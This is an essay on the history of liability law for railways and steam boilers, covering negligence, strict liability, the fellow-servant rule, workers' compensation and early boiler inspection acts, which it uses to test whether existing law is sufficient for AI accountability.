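# What past liability regimes for novel machines predict about AI accountability

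## Liability, regulation and what history can be asked

Liability law is the set of rules for deciding who bears the loss when a person, a business or a machine injures somebody. In English-speaking countries most of it is tort law, which covers civil wrongs, other than breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. Judges made most of this law case by case and in general terms, so a court can apply it to a machine that no legislature has considered. Railways, steam boilers, motor cars and medical devices injured people before anyone had written a law for them. Courts applied the general law of accidents, and legislatures later added inspection, insurance, compensation schemes or approval before sale.

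Something similar is now happening with artificial intelligence. Injured people and their families are suing AI companies, a few legislatures have passed statutes, and lawyers disagree about how much more the law needs. The history of older machines offers some evidence on that disagreement, but interpreting it takes a little knowledge of law and economics.

### What an injured person must prove

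Negligence is the default rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, lists four elements, all of which a plaintiff (the person suing) must ordinarily prove to win. If a laundry's boiler bursts and scalds a passer-by, the passer-by must show that the laundry owed a duty of reasonable care to people in the street, and that it breached the duty, perhaps by running the boiler without a safety valve. The passer-by must also have suffered damage of a kind that courts recognise, such as burns or broken windows. Courts are much less willing to hear a negligence claim for lost revenue alone. The fourth element, causation, requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which typically means that the laundry could reasonably have anticipated the harm.

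Breach is the vaguest element of negligence, and the best-known attempt to define it comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had adjusted its lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller pierced the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but it sank because nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Its attendant had left twenty-one hours before it broke loose. To decide whether the barge's owner was also negligent, the federal judge Hand (1947) reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the loss if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L.

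For example, a boiler owner could fit a safety valve for $500. Without it, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance, over the valve's working life, of an explosion that does $1 million of damage. The expected loss, P times L, is $1,000, so an owner who leaves the valve off is negligent. If the valve cost $1,200, the owner would not be negligent, and a neighbour whose house the explosion wrecked would recover nothing in negligence. The $1,000 figure is the right comparison only if the valve removes the danger completely, because the price of a precaution should be compared with the loss it would avert. If the valve prevented only one explosion in three, that loss would be about $333, and leaving off the $500 valve would be reasonable.

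Hand put no numbers into his formula and held only that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away. He remarked that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The formula helps organise an argument about carelessness, but it is awkward to apply to new machines because nobody yet has the accident record needed to estimate P, the probability of an accident.

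Plaintiffs also have difficulty with evidence, because the proof of what went wrong is usually in the defendant's workshop or files. *Res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a court infer negligence from an accident of a kind that rarely happens without it. If a crate drops from a warehouse window on to a pedestrian, the pedestrian need not show who let go of it. The inference is permissive, meaning that it gets the plaintiff's case to a jury, which may still find for the defendant. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan relies on this point in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Products liability has a similar rule, the malfunction doctrine, which lets a plaintiff prove a defect from the way a product failed, without identifying the fault. Both rules depend on experience of what ordinarily happens, which may not exist for a machine in its first years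 of use.

Under strict liability, the plaintiff must still prove damage and causation but not breach, so the defendant's care no longer matters. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts weigh the size of the risk, how far reasonable care could reduce it, and how common and valuable the activity is. They are also quite hesitant to extend strict liability to new activities.

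In products liability, the plaintiff must prove a defect rather than a breach of duty. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant sold the product and was in the business of selling such products, that the defect existed at the time of sale, and that it caused an injury. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, give the usual division into manufacturing defects (this unit came out wrong), design defects (every unit is wrong) and inadequate warnings. Products liability is only partly strict, although lawyers often describe the whole field that way. The maker's care is irrelevant to a manufacturing defect, but for a design defect many courts compare the design with alternatives the maker could have used, much as in Hand's negligence test. For AI, a threshold question is whether software is a product or a service. If it is a service,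 the plaintiff must prove negligence. Ramakrishnan found that no state court had clearly resolved this question.

Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for a tort that an employee commits in the course of the job, however careful the employer was, though generally not for the torts of an independent contractor. The plaintiff must still prove that the employee committed the tort. (An employer who hires or supervises badly is liable for its own negligence, which is a separate claim.) The economist Shavell gives two reasons for the rule in his survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005). The employer often understands the danger better than the employee and can control how the work is done, and the employer has money when the employee has none.

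### How much care, and how much activity

The choice between negligence and strict liability affects more than who wins lawsuits. Shavell writes the total cost of a risky activity as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm if one happens. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both care and harm, so chooses the x that minimizes the total. Under negligence, the injurer chooses the same x because spending less brings liability and spending more has no further benefit for the injurer.

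So strict liability and negligence produce the same care if courts set the negligence standard correctly, but that is a demanding condition. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it must also determine the best level of care and how much care the defendant actually took. Some of that care leaves no trace, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example.

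Strict liability and negligence differ in how much of the activity goes on, a point first developed in Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In the boiler example, suppose a valve costs $500 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The valve averts $900 of expected loss, so the owner must fit it, but $100 of expected loss remains. Suppose the boiler is worth $550 a year to its owner. Under negligence, the owner buys the valve, owes nothing for any explosion that still occurs, and gains $50 a year by running the boiler. Under strict liability, the owner's expected cost is $600, so the owner doesn't run it. The boiler isn't worth running once everyone's losses are counted, but the owner still runs it under negligence because the neighbours bear the remaining $100.

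Shavell makes the same point about a motorist who drives carefully but too much. If careful taxi drivers never pay for the pedestrians they hit, fares are too low and people take too many rides.

This is a good argument for strict liability, but its assumptions do not always hold, because victims choose their activities too. Pedestrians who know they will be fully compensated have no reason to walk less along dangerous roads, and Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both sides to the right level of activity. The better rule depends on whose activity it is more important to restrain.

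The model also assumes that the injurer receives the whole benefit of the activity. Ramakrishnan's case against strict liability for AI developers begins with the possibility that they don't. Much of the good that a foundation model does (a general-purpose AI model, trained on broad data and adapted to many uses) may go to people who never pay its developer. A developer who bears all the harm but collects only part of the benefit will do too little of the activity. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work?* makes a historical version of this argument, blaming the expansion of American tort liability for vaccine makers leaving the market and for the sharp rise in the price of malpractice insurance. Its evidence is mostly timing, and much else changed in the 1970s. Still, the possibility that a liability rule suppresses useful machines is worth considering for every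 machine in the record.

### When regulation does better

A lawsuit comes after somebody is hurt, whereas ex ante regulation applies rules, inspection or approval before harm occurs. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between the two.

If a firm understands its own risks better than any official could, it makes sense to let the firm choose its precautions and hold it liable for the harm it causes. If officials know more, they should set the rules. Liability gives a firm too little reason to prevent harm it could never pay for. Some injurers also escape suit. People who breathe in an odourless carcinogen, for example, may not know that anyone has harmed them, and van der Merwe and colleagues make the same point about a person whose bank login is stolen with the help of AI.

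The remaining consideration is administrative cost, which can favor either liability or regulation. Liability is cheaper for rare accidents, because courts cost money only when harm happens, while inspectors draw salaries every year. But an inspector can check the height of a factory chimney in minutes, and millions of separate lawsuits over its smoke would be very expensive.

Under these tests, liability suits a collision between two strangers and regulation suits toxic air pollution. Most machines fall somewhere in between, and Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that using both is generally better than using either alone. Regulators make mistakes because they know too little about the risk, while liability falls short because some injurers are never sued or cannot pay. Since these weaknesses have different causes, each tool can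 partly make up for the other's.

Liability and regulation also affect each other. Courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, but obeying the rule does not usually protect a defendant whom a jury finds careless. A legislature can change that. In the United States, where tort law is mostly state law, Congress can go further and block lawsuits under state law by passing a federal statute, which lawyers call preemption. A regulator's approval may then replace the lawsuit.

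### Three questions, and the claim they test

Three questions help compare the liability rules for machines as different as locomotives, pacemakers and chatbots: who pays for an injury, what the injured person must prove to get the money, and who, if anyone, checks the machine before it does harm. The payer may be the victim, the owner, the manufacturer, an insurer, or a no-fault compensation scheme, which pays fixed or limited sums regardless of who was to blame. The answer to one question often changes how much the others matter. For example, making fault easier to prove is little use against a defendant with no money, and a certificate of inspection can become the defendant's strongest evidence at trial.

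We can answer all three questions fairly well from statutes and court reports, but these are a poorer guide to whether the legal answers were good ones. When a legislature creates an inspectorate, we learn that enough people wanted one, but not that the courts had failed, since legislators also respond to a single dreadful accident or to an industry that would like fewer competitors. To judge a change, we need to know what was going wrong before it, what happened to injuries and payments afterwards, and whether something else, such as better steel, could account for any improvement. Four kinds of machine is also a small sample.

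The claim to test against this record is that existing law is enough for AI, which can mean two things. The weaker version is that existing law already applies to AI, so an injured person can sue whoever built the system (the developer) or put it to use in a business or service (the deployer) without a new statute. Van der Merwe and colleagues hold this view, though Ramakrishnan adds that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers so far.

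The strongest version of the claim is that existing law needs no additions. Dickinson (2026) comes closest to this in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that the most powerful tools are "already on the books", though he allows that new technology occasionally calls for new law. John Villasenor takes a milder position in Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*. He sees no need for "a whole new set of laws" but expects courts to rework their test for defective designs so that it works for systems that keep changing after they are sold.

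One can accept the weak form without accepting the strong one. Van der Merwe and colleagues, for example, think that tort law applies to AI developers today but cannot adequately substitute for regulation.

Judges change the law too, so it is unclear whether a doctrine that a court invents for a new machine counts as an addition to the general law. Dickinson would say it is the common law working as it should. It seems fairest to test the strong form on that reading, which is the easiest to defend. The history of an old machine then counts against the strong form only if judges had time to adapt the general law and people still went uncompensated, or kept getting hurt, until a legislature, an insurer or an inspector stepped in.

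## Railways, 1830–1917: from fault to compensation for workers

Steam trains began running regularly between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. English law already had two responses to an accident on the line. An injured survivor could sue, and after a death a coroner's jury could confiscate the object that caused it. The right to sue ended when the victim died, so a railway company that might owe damages for carelessly breaking a passenger's leg owed the family nothing if it killed the passenger.

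### Forfeiting the thing that killed

Lawyers called the confiscated object a deodand, a gift to God. The owner forfeited it, or its value, to the Crown or to whoever held the Crown's right locally. Kirton-Darling, in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, describes a thirteenth-century Londoner who was drunk and fell from the top of a stair. The jurors valued the stair at sixpence. Jurors needed no proof that anybody had been careless, and they could set the value more or less as they liked. The money sometimes went to the bereaved. In 1825, a London hairdresser's widow received the £50 deodand after a coach and horses ran over her husband.

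Railways made the sums much larger. On Christmas Eve 1841 a train hit a landslide at Sonning and nine people died. The Great Western Railway had placed its third-class coaches near the engine, and the heavy goods that made up most of the train crushed them. The jury attached "great blame" to the company and imposed a deodand of £1,000. *The Times* reported that friends of the dead would receive £100 each. People then petitioned the lord of the manor, who wrote to the paper that he was not sure the money would be his. The company's accounts show that it paid hospital bills for the injured, but it apparently never paid him.

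Kirton-Darling describes a run of cases in the early 1840s in which the Court of Queen's Bench struck down other large deodands on technicalities. A jury under Thomas Wakley, a coroner and radical MP, imposed £2,000 on a railway company that had kept on an employee with a record of gross offences. Wakley checked the paperwork with the Attorney-General and leading counsel, who both thought it sound, but the judges still struck down the deodand.

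In 1846 Parliament abolished the deodand and passed the Fatal Accidents Act, which let a dead person's relatives claim damages. Lord Campbell introduced both bills. According to Hansard, in the Lords that April he called the existing law "highly discreditable" and warned that a single railway company could muster eighty votes against reform in the Commons.

The exchange also benefited the railways. Deodands were erratic but required no proof of fault, whereas relatives who sued under the new Act had to prove negligence. They could also win only if the victim could have won had he lived. That second condition soon mattered a great deal to the families of railway workers.

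### Fault, and three ways for a worker to lose

*Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* (Gifford, 2018) reports that most historians agree American law moved from something like strict liability in 1820 to negligence as the general rule by 1870. The older rule rarely helped victims in practice, because few defendants could pay, courts did not let parties testify in their own cases, and lawyers usually could not legally work for a share of the winnings. States began removing these obstacles around the middle of the century, so suing became more practical at about the time judges began requiring victims to prove more.

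Workers had the most to prove. In their cases, Gifford reports, most courts held that an employer who followed the custom of the trade was not negligent. Under this rule, a railroad was not negligent for using dangerous equipment if every other railroad used it too.

A worker who proved negligence still faced three defences. Under contributory negligence, any carelessness by the worker defeated the whole claim, however badly the company had behaved. Under assumption of risk, a worker who knew of a danger and stayed in the job was treated as having accepted it. The fellow-servant rule, which English lawyers called common employment, removed the employer's vicarious liability when one employee injured another.

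Historians usually trace the fellow-servant rule to an accident with a butcher's van, which Stein (2003) reconstructs in *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort of Negligence*. In May 1835 Charles Priestley, who worked for the butcher Thomas Fowler, set out with a load of mutton so heavy that four horses could not at first move it. The driver protested, and Fowler called the driver a damned fool. The front axle later gave way, and about four hundredweight of meat fell on Priestley and broke his thigh. He spent nineteen weeks at an inn, which cost £50. A jury awarded him £100, but the Court of Exchequer overturned the award, warning that such liability would "carry us to an alarming extent".

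At the trial, however, Priestley complained that Fowler had overloaded a defective van, and nobody blamed a fellow employee. Stein therefore argues that the English fellow-servant rule began with *Hutchinson v. York, Newcastle & Berwick Railway* in 1850, and that later lawyers read it back into *Priestley*. Hutchinson was a railway employee who died when two of the company's trains collided, and his family sued under the Fatal Accidents Act. Parliament had given families that right to sue four years earlier, but the judges held that a family could not recover if a fellow employee's mistake had caused the death.

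The fullest defence of the rule is in an American case, *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation*, decided in 1842. Farwell drove engines for the company at two dollars a day, more than he had earned as a machinist. In October 1837 his train ran off the track at a switch that another employee had allegedly left in the wrong position, and a wheel destroyed his right hand. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts held that the company owed him nothing.

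Shaw gave two main reasons. The first was that an employee agrees to the ordinary risks of a job, and the law presumes that the wage includes payment for them. The second was that employees are well placed to keep each other safe, because each can watch the others, report carelessness, and leave if the employer does nothing.

Farwell's lawyer objected that an engine driver cannot watch a switch-tender who works miles away in another department. Shaw replied that courts could never draw the line between departments, since even two men at different fires in one blacksmith's shop may work independently. That explains why an exception would be hard to administer, but not how Farwell could have protected himself. Shaw's argument that wages already compensate for danger is better, though it assumes that workers knew the odds and could bargain over them. Even if every driver's pay included a fair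 premium for danger, the premium would be too small to support a driver who lost a hand.

Shaw's examples show how much liability depended on the contract. A passenger hurt in the same derailment could have sued the company for the switch-tender's mistake. If one company had owned the track and another the trains, Shaw thought, Farwell himself might have had a claim against the owner of the track, even though the danger and his power to avoid it would have been the same.

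Shaw's opinion was narrower than its reputation suggests. He expressly left open whether an employer would be liable for a defective engine, and he assumed that the company had chosen a competent switch-tender. Later English judges were less cautious, and Stein (2008), in *Victorian Tort Liability For Workplace Injuries*, concludes that they interpreted the law to resist employers' liability.

### Prussia's rule

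In 1838, when its only railway line ran 34 kilometres from Berlin to Potsdam, Prussia instead made railway companies liable by statute for all damage to passengers, goods and other people. According to Brüggemeier's *Risk and Strict Liability* (2012), a company could escape liability only by proving that the victim was at fault or that an unavoidable outside event had caused the damage. The inherent danger of railways did not count as such an event. The jurist Savigny, whose opinion shaped the final wording, seems to have borrowed from the Roman rule that made innkeepers and ship's carriers liable for their customers' goods. Prussian courts later applied the statute to railway workers, which the legislators had not intended.

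Prussia's railways still grew rapidly, and Brüggemeier finds that the statute did not hold them back. This is the closest the record comes to a test of whether strict liability stifles a young industry. The test is imperfect because companies could contract out of the statute and regularly did, first with passengers and later with their own workers. Legislators closed the first loophole in 1861 and the second in 1869. An imperial act of 1871 then extended a binding version, covering death and personal injury, to all of Germany.

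Most countries made smaller changes to their law. Ernst, in *General introduction*, summarises a study of England, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, and reports that railways left the basic rules on fault and vicarious liability unchanged. Legislators and courts instead "branched out", adding a growing number of rules to the general law of accidents. France tightened safety regulations and made companies that broke them pay compensation, while Sweden passed a statute to strengthen vicarious liability.

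### Was the fault rule a subsidy?

American railroad accidents killed about 6,000 people a year in the 1890s and injured another 40,000, according to figures Gifford collects. The death rate among railroad workers in 1890 was 314 per 100,000. At that rate, a worker had about a 6 per cent chance of dying in a railroad accident over twenty years on the job. In some jobs the yearly rate was three or four times as high, so the twenty-year chance was roughly one in five.

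British railways were not obviously safer for workers than American ones. Ernst cites a royal commission's finding that an average of 1,308 people a year died on British railways between 1872 and 1875, including 741 employees. In 1875 about 3 in every 1,000 employees died, close to the American rate fifteen years later.

Very few of these workers or their families could expect damages, and historians disagree about why. Morton Horwitz argued that judges replaced strict liability with negligence to subsidise new industries. Legislatures had paid for canals openly, but larger cash grants to railways would have meant higher taxes and a political fight. Changing legal doctrine attracted less attention. Lawrence Friedman doubted that Shaw consciously set out to help the railroads and wrote that "There was no conspiracy", only a widespread consensus that railways were a good thing.

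Gary Schwartz examined case reports from California and New Hampshire and found that courts often let plaintiffs recover from railroads, were uneasy about contributory negligence, and were reluctant to accept economic need as an excuse for taking risks. He argued that negligence evolved from older law. Gifford answers that Schwartz left out New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, where much of the industry was, and that nobody disputes where the law ended up.

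Gifford himself thinks technology was the main reason judges chose negligence. Locomotives hit people with far more force than horses or human hands could, so injuries became more severe and the total that companies might owe rose. Judges weighed that total against the usefulness of railways. He later turns this explanation into a general model with four factors. He treats liberal political ideas, liability insurance and the new class of injury lawyers as largely consequences of industrialisation.

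Technology seems to explain why the law had to deal with so many injuries, but it can't alone explain the rule the law adopted, because Prussia had the same locomotives and chose nearly the opposite rule. One of the leading American negligence opinions, Shaw's in *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), concerned a man who hit another in the eye with a stick while beating two fighting dogs apart, and no machine was involved.

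Horwitz's claim about motive is also hard to prove, though some judges did have investment in mind. In 1853 the Supreme Court of Tennessee, while upholding an award to a passenger, wrote that liability should be reasonable so that "men may not be deterred" from putting capital into railways. Railway companies thought the liability rule was worth fighting over. Wilde's *Railway Sparks* shows that when landowners wanted a stricter statute on fires started by locomotive sparks, railway interests in Parliament blocked it.

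The subsidy thesis is most persuasive when applied to employees. Whatever Shaw intended, the fellow-servant rule moved a large cost from companies to their employees, even where negligence was admitted.

### Inspectors, couplers and brakes

While judges worked out who should pay for accidents, legislators began to monitor the railways. The *Railway Regulation Act 1840* required companies to notify the Board of Trade, a government department, before opening a British railway. It also allowed the Board to appoint inspectors and demand returns from the companies. The *Railway Regulation Act 1842* gave companies forty-eight hours to report an accident.

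These inspectors had weak powers for a long time. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* (Irish Statute Book) allowed an inspector to enter any station or works and summon witnesses, but an official appointed to inquire into an accident could exercise no "powers of interference in the affairs of any company". The inspectors relied heavily on publicity. The deaths of 1872 to 1875 came after three decades of this regime, although traffic had grown enormously and nobody knows how many people would have died without the inspectors. Parliament gave the Board of Trade a specific power to inspect for dangers to railway workers only in the *Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act, 1900* (Irish Statute Book).

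The United States regulated later but told companies what to install. On a nineteenth-century American freight train, a brakeman coupled two cars by standing between them as they came together, guiding an iron link into a socket and dropping in a pin. To slow the train, he ran along the roofs and turned a brake wheel on each car. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required railroads in interstate commerce to fit couplers that locked on impact, and enough power brakes for the driver to control the train from the engine. Regulators extended the deadline from 1898 to 1900. Under the Act, a worker injured by an unlawfully equipped car was no longer deemed to have assumed the risk.

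Negligence law was badly suited to this problem. The old coupler was customary, so under the rule on trade custom a railroad was not negligent for using it. Railroads also exchanged freight cars constantly, so an automatic coupler was of little use to one railroad until the others had bought compatible ones. A common deadline could make them all switch together, which a lawsuit against a single company could not do.

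Coupling accidents became rarer as railroads fitted the new equipment. Signals, train weights and traffic were changing in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the Act. Still, the decline casts doubt on the habit of blaming the workers. Ernst mentions German studies that attributed about 90 per cent of accidents to the employees' own fault. A brakeman who misjudged his step between two moving cars was at fault in that sense, but a better coupler would have saved him.

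### Paying without asking who was to blame

Safer equipment did not help people who were already hurt, and Germany was the first country to stop relying mainly on lawsuits to compensate them. In 1871, according to Brüggemeier, heavy industry defeated a proposal to extend the railways' strict liability to other dangerous businesses. In 1884 the government instead required industrial firms to carry accident insurance that paid injured workers regardless of fault.

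The German scheme also provides the best-measured result in this part of the record. Guinnane and Streb report in *Incentives that saved lives* that it succeeded in compensating workers and their survivors but was less successful at another of its aims, limiting the growth of accidents. They blame the way the law set premiums. Firms belonged to mutual insurance groups, and their premiums depended more on the group's record than on their own. If a hundred equal firms share all their costs, a firm that spends money to prevent 1,000 marks of claims saves only 10 marks itself, and the other ninety-nine firms save the rest. Compensation without fault can therefore weaken the incentive for safety that liability is supposed to give, unless the premiums restore it.

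Britain's first reform, the Employers' Liability Act of 1880, limited the fellow-servant rule in some situations but still required workers to prove negligence. The Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 dropped that requirement for railways, factories, mines and a few other dangerous workplaces. The employer owed an injured worker half of his previous earnings, up to £1 a week, unless the worker's own serious and wilful misconduct had caused the accident. The worker could choose to sue for full damages instead. Employers did not have to insure, so an injured worker might not be paid if the firm had no money.

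This is the clearest evidence so far against the idea that general accident law needs no additions. English judges had sixty years between *Priestley* and the 1897 Act to adapt the law to industrial injuries. They spent much of that time making it harder for injured workers to recover damages, and Parliament finally bypassed them.

American states followed a similar path. They first relied on ordinary lawsuits, then passed employers' liability acts that removed some defences but still required proof of negligence, and then adopted compensation, according to Rutgers University's *Historical Development of Workmen's Compensation*. American experts travelled to Europe between 1909 and 1911 to study the schemes there, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Will COVID-19 Shock Workplace Injury Law*.

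Under the American bargain, workers gave up the chance of full damages in return for a smaller but much more certain payment. Employers paid for many more accidents but no longer risked a large verdict. How much this appealed to employers depended on how often the old defences still defeated workers' claims. Suppose ten workers each lose $1,000 and the three defences defeat eight of their claims. Lawsuits then cost the employer $2,000, while a scheme that covers half of each worker's loss costs $5,000. If a legislature abolishes the defences and seven workers win, lawsuits cost $7,000 and compensation is cheaper.

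Some legislatures applied that pressure deliberately. Kansas's 1911 compensation act was optional, but employers who rejected it lost their common-law defences, as the Kansas Historical Society's *Development of Common and Employer's Liability Law in Kansas* explains. An optional law was also easier to defend in court.

In *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway* (1911), New York's highest court struck down the state's compulsory compensation law. An injured switchman had claimed compensation for an accident that was nobody's fault, and the court held that making a blameless employer pay took its property without due process of law. New York's voters amended the state constitution in 1913, and the legislature passed a new compensation law.

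The US Supreme Court settled the federal question in *New York Central Railroad v. White* (1917). Jacob White died while working as a night watchman guarding materials for a new station, and his widow claimed under New York's new compensation law. The railroad argued, much as the South Buffalo had, that liability without fault was unconstitutional. The Court unanimously upheld the law. It reasoned that nobody has a right to keep a common-law rule unchanged, and that this law gave each side something in return for what it took away. It did not decide whether a state could abolish the right to sue without putting something reasonable in its place.

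White's widow also had to show that he was not working in interstate commerce, because a separate federal law covered railroad workers who were. That law, the Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908, abolished the fellow-servant rule for them and made contributory negligence reduce damages rather than bar recovery. A brakeman who lost $10,000 and was a quarter to blame could now recover $7,500 instead of nothing, but he still had to prove that the railroad was negligent. The Act remains in force, so railroad workers, whose injuries did much to discredit the fault rule, are among the few American workers who must still prove fault to be compensated for an injury at work.

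## Steam boilers, 1838–1915: inspection, insurance and a technical code

Boilers were a harder test of negligence law than locomotives because, after an explosion, often nobody could say what had happened. The blast scattered the boiler and frequently killed whoever had been tending it, and for decades engineers disagreed about why boilers exploded. Witnesses to a railway accident could usually say what had happened, such as that a switch had been in the wrong position or a brakeman had stood between two cars. Boilers were also the first machines for which the US government wrote safety rules.

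### Why boilers burst

Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 steamboat explosions on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries over about three decades, against 45 in the rest of the country. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe the usual boilers on these western boats as a row of up to seven wrought-iron cylinders, each about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick.

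Steam pressure stretches the wall of a cylindrical boiler around its circumference. The stress is S = pD/2t, where p is the pressure, D the diameter and t the wall thickness. A typical western boiler was 42 inches in diameter with a wall 0.25 inches thick, so at 110 pounds per square inch the stress was 110 × 42 / (2 × 0.25), or 9,240 pounds per square inch. Good wrought iron could bear roughly five times as much, so a sound boiler had a wide margin. But rust that halved the wall's thickness doubled the stress, and iron that became red-hot lost most of its strength.

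Red-hot iron was a common danger because the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the engine's main shaft and stopped whenever the boat stopped. Crews kept the fires burning at the landing to save time, so the water level fell and the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. Langlois and colleagues report that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks. When a weakened shell opened, the pressure dropped, and some of the water, which was far above its normal boiling point, flashed into steam.

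Few people in the early 1800s understood why boilers exploded. A panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council in 1817 investigated explosions but reached no definite conclusion about the cause. One popular theory was that water inside a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. Another was that cold water entering an overheated boiler turned instantly into steam at enormous pressure.

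In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House of Representatives told the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society for the mechanical arts in Philadelphia, to run experiments. Historians consider this payment the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tested boilers and blew some up in a quarry. The team found that water did not decompose into explosive gas. Injecting water into a boiler full of hot steam lowered the pressure, and injecting more lowered it further. The team also showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure.

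The results were slow to reach people working on the rivers. The Institute published its report in its journal and printed only 500 separate copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued a new report with long extracts from the Institute's, and the government printed 10,000 copies.

To win in court, a plaintiff had to show what the owner had done wrong and that it had caused the explosion. Some plaintiffs had experts who could examine the wreckage. In *Porée v. Cannon*, a Louisiana case of 1859, engineers concluded from the boiler fragments that there had been too little water. Plaintiffs had much less evidence when the fragments were at the bottom of the river. *Res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself, was a doubtful substitute because engineers still argued about exploding hydrogen and nobody could yet say how often boilers burst without carelessness.

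### The 1838 Act: an explosion as evidence

On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded just after it left a landing near Cincinnati. About 150 people died or disappeared. The Senate had already passed a safety bill, and the disaster pushed the House to act. In July Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*.

Section 13 made the bursting of a boiler "full prima facie evidence" of negligence in any lawsuit against a steamboat's owner, meaning enough for the plaintiff to win unless the owner rebutted it. The owner could still win by showing that neither he nor his crew had been careless, so this was not strict liability. It was stronger than *res ipsa loquitur*, though, because a jury that heard no convincing rebuttal had to find for the plaintiff.

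An Ohio case of the 1860s, *Bradley v. Northern Transportation Co.*, shows that this presumption of negligence could decide a case. A boiler explosion had killed a ship's cook named Murphy, and the trial judge told the jury that Murphy's side had to prove its case by the greater weight of the evidence. On appeal, the judges ordered a new trial. They held that the plaintiff should win if the evidence was evenly balanced, or if there was no evidence of negligence besides the explosion. The presumption thus made the owner, rather than the victim, bear the loss when the evidence didn't settle whether the owner had been negligent. Legislators have since considered similar presumptions for AI.

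The Act's presumption was a sensible response to explosions that nobody could explain, but it had little effect. Langlois and colleagues report that few people ever sued under the Act. They mention attitudes to lawsuits at the time and that many steamboat owners were judgment-proof, meaning they had too little money to pay damages. The presumption did not help victims collect damages from an owner whose only valuable property was destroyed in the explosion.

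The Act's inspections were weak too. A federal district judge appointed the inspectors, who had to examine boilers every six months and certify whether, in their opinion, they were "sound and fit for use". Congress prescribed no test and no standard of soundness. The boat's owner paid five dollars for each inspection, which Langlois and colleagues say was the inspector's only income from the work. An inspector who failed many boats could expect fewer customers. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and even an honest one was close to useless, because looking at a boiler does not reveal how much pressure it can stand.

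A congressional document soon stated that the law "falls far short" of protecting the public and counted 41 steamboat accidents on western waters in 1839. The figures that Langlois and colleagues use imply about seven boiler explosions on those rivers that year, so most of the 41 accidents were probably collisions, fires and boats hitting sunken trees.

### The 1852 Act: tests, stamped iron and licences

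On 28 July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson River after racing another steamboat. It had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers, and at least seventy people died. Congress passed a new Steamboat Act thirty-three days later. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the Washington University Law Review that draws lessons from steamboats for AI regulation, treats the Act as a hasty reaction to this disaster. The fire may well explain the Act's timing, but it is less likely to explain the contents, since the Act has forty-four sections, many of them highly technical, and complaints about the old law went back more than ten years.

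The 1852 Act replaced the inspector's opinion with a measurement. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times the boat's maximum allowed working pressure. A boiler meant to work at 100 pounds per square inch had to hold 150. Because water hardly compresses, a boiler that failed this test cracked or leaked rather than exploding. A new 42-inch boiler with quarter-inch walls could work at no more than 110 pounds, and inspectors rated other boilers by comparing their strength with this one's.

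Other rules dealt with the known causes of explosions. Manufacturers had to stamp boiler plates with their name and the quality of the iron. Each boat needed a way to feed water to its boilers while stopped, and soft metal plugs that would melt and release steam if a boiler overheated. Inspectors could lock one safety valve to keep it out of the crew's control. Anybody who tampered with a valve to raise the pressure faced a $200 penalty and up to eighteen months in prison.

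Engineers and pilots on passenger boats now needed a yearly licence, which inspectors could revoke for negligence. Steamboat owners had pushed for this themselves. Langlois and colleagues suggest one reason was that an owner who hired a properly trained engineer paid more than a rival who didn't, and licensing forced both to hire one.

Congress also put the inspectors on government salaries. Owners still paid a yearly fee of $20 to $35, but it now went to the government instead of the inspectors. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the local boards and collected evidence for Congress on the causes of explosions.

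Officials with this much power could also make mistakes. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) studies the Evans safety guard, a controversial device that the Treasury introduced under the Act and that working engineers resisted. Bernhardt considers it a failure of scientific technology in the new inspection service.

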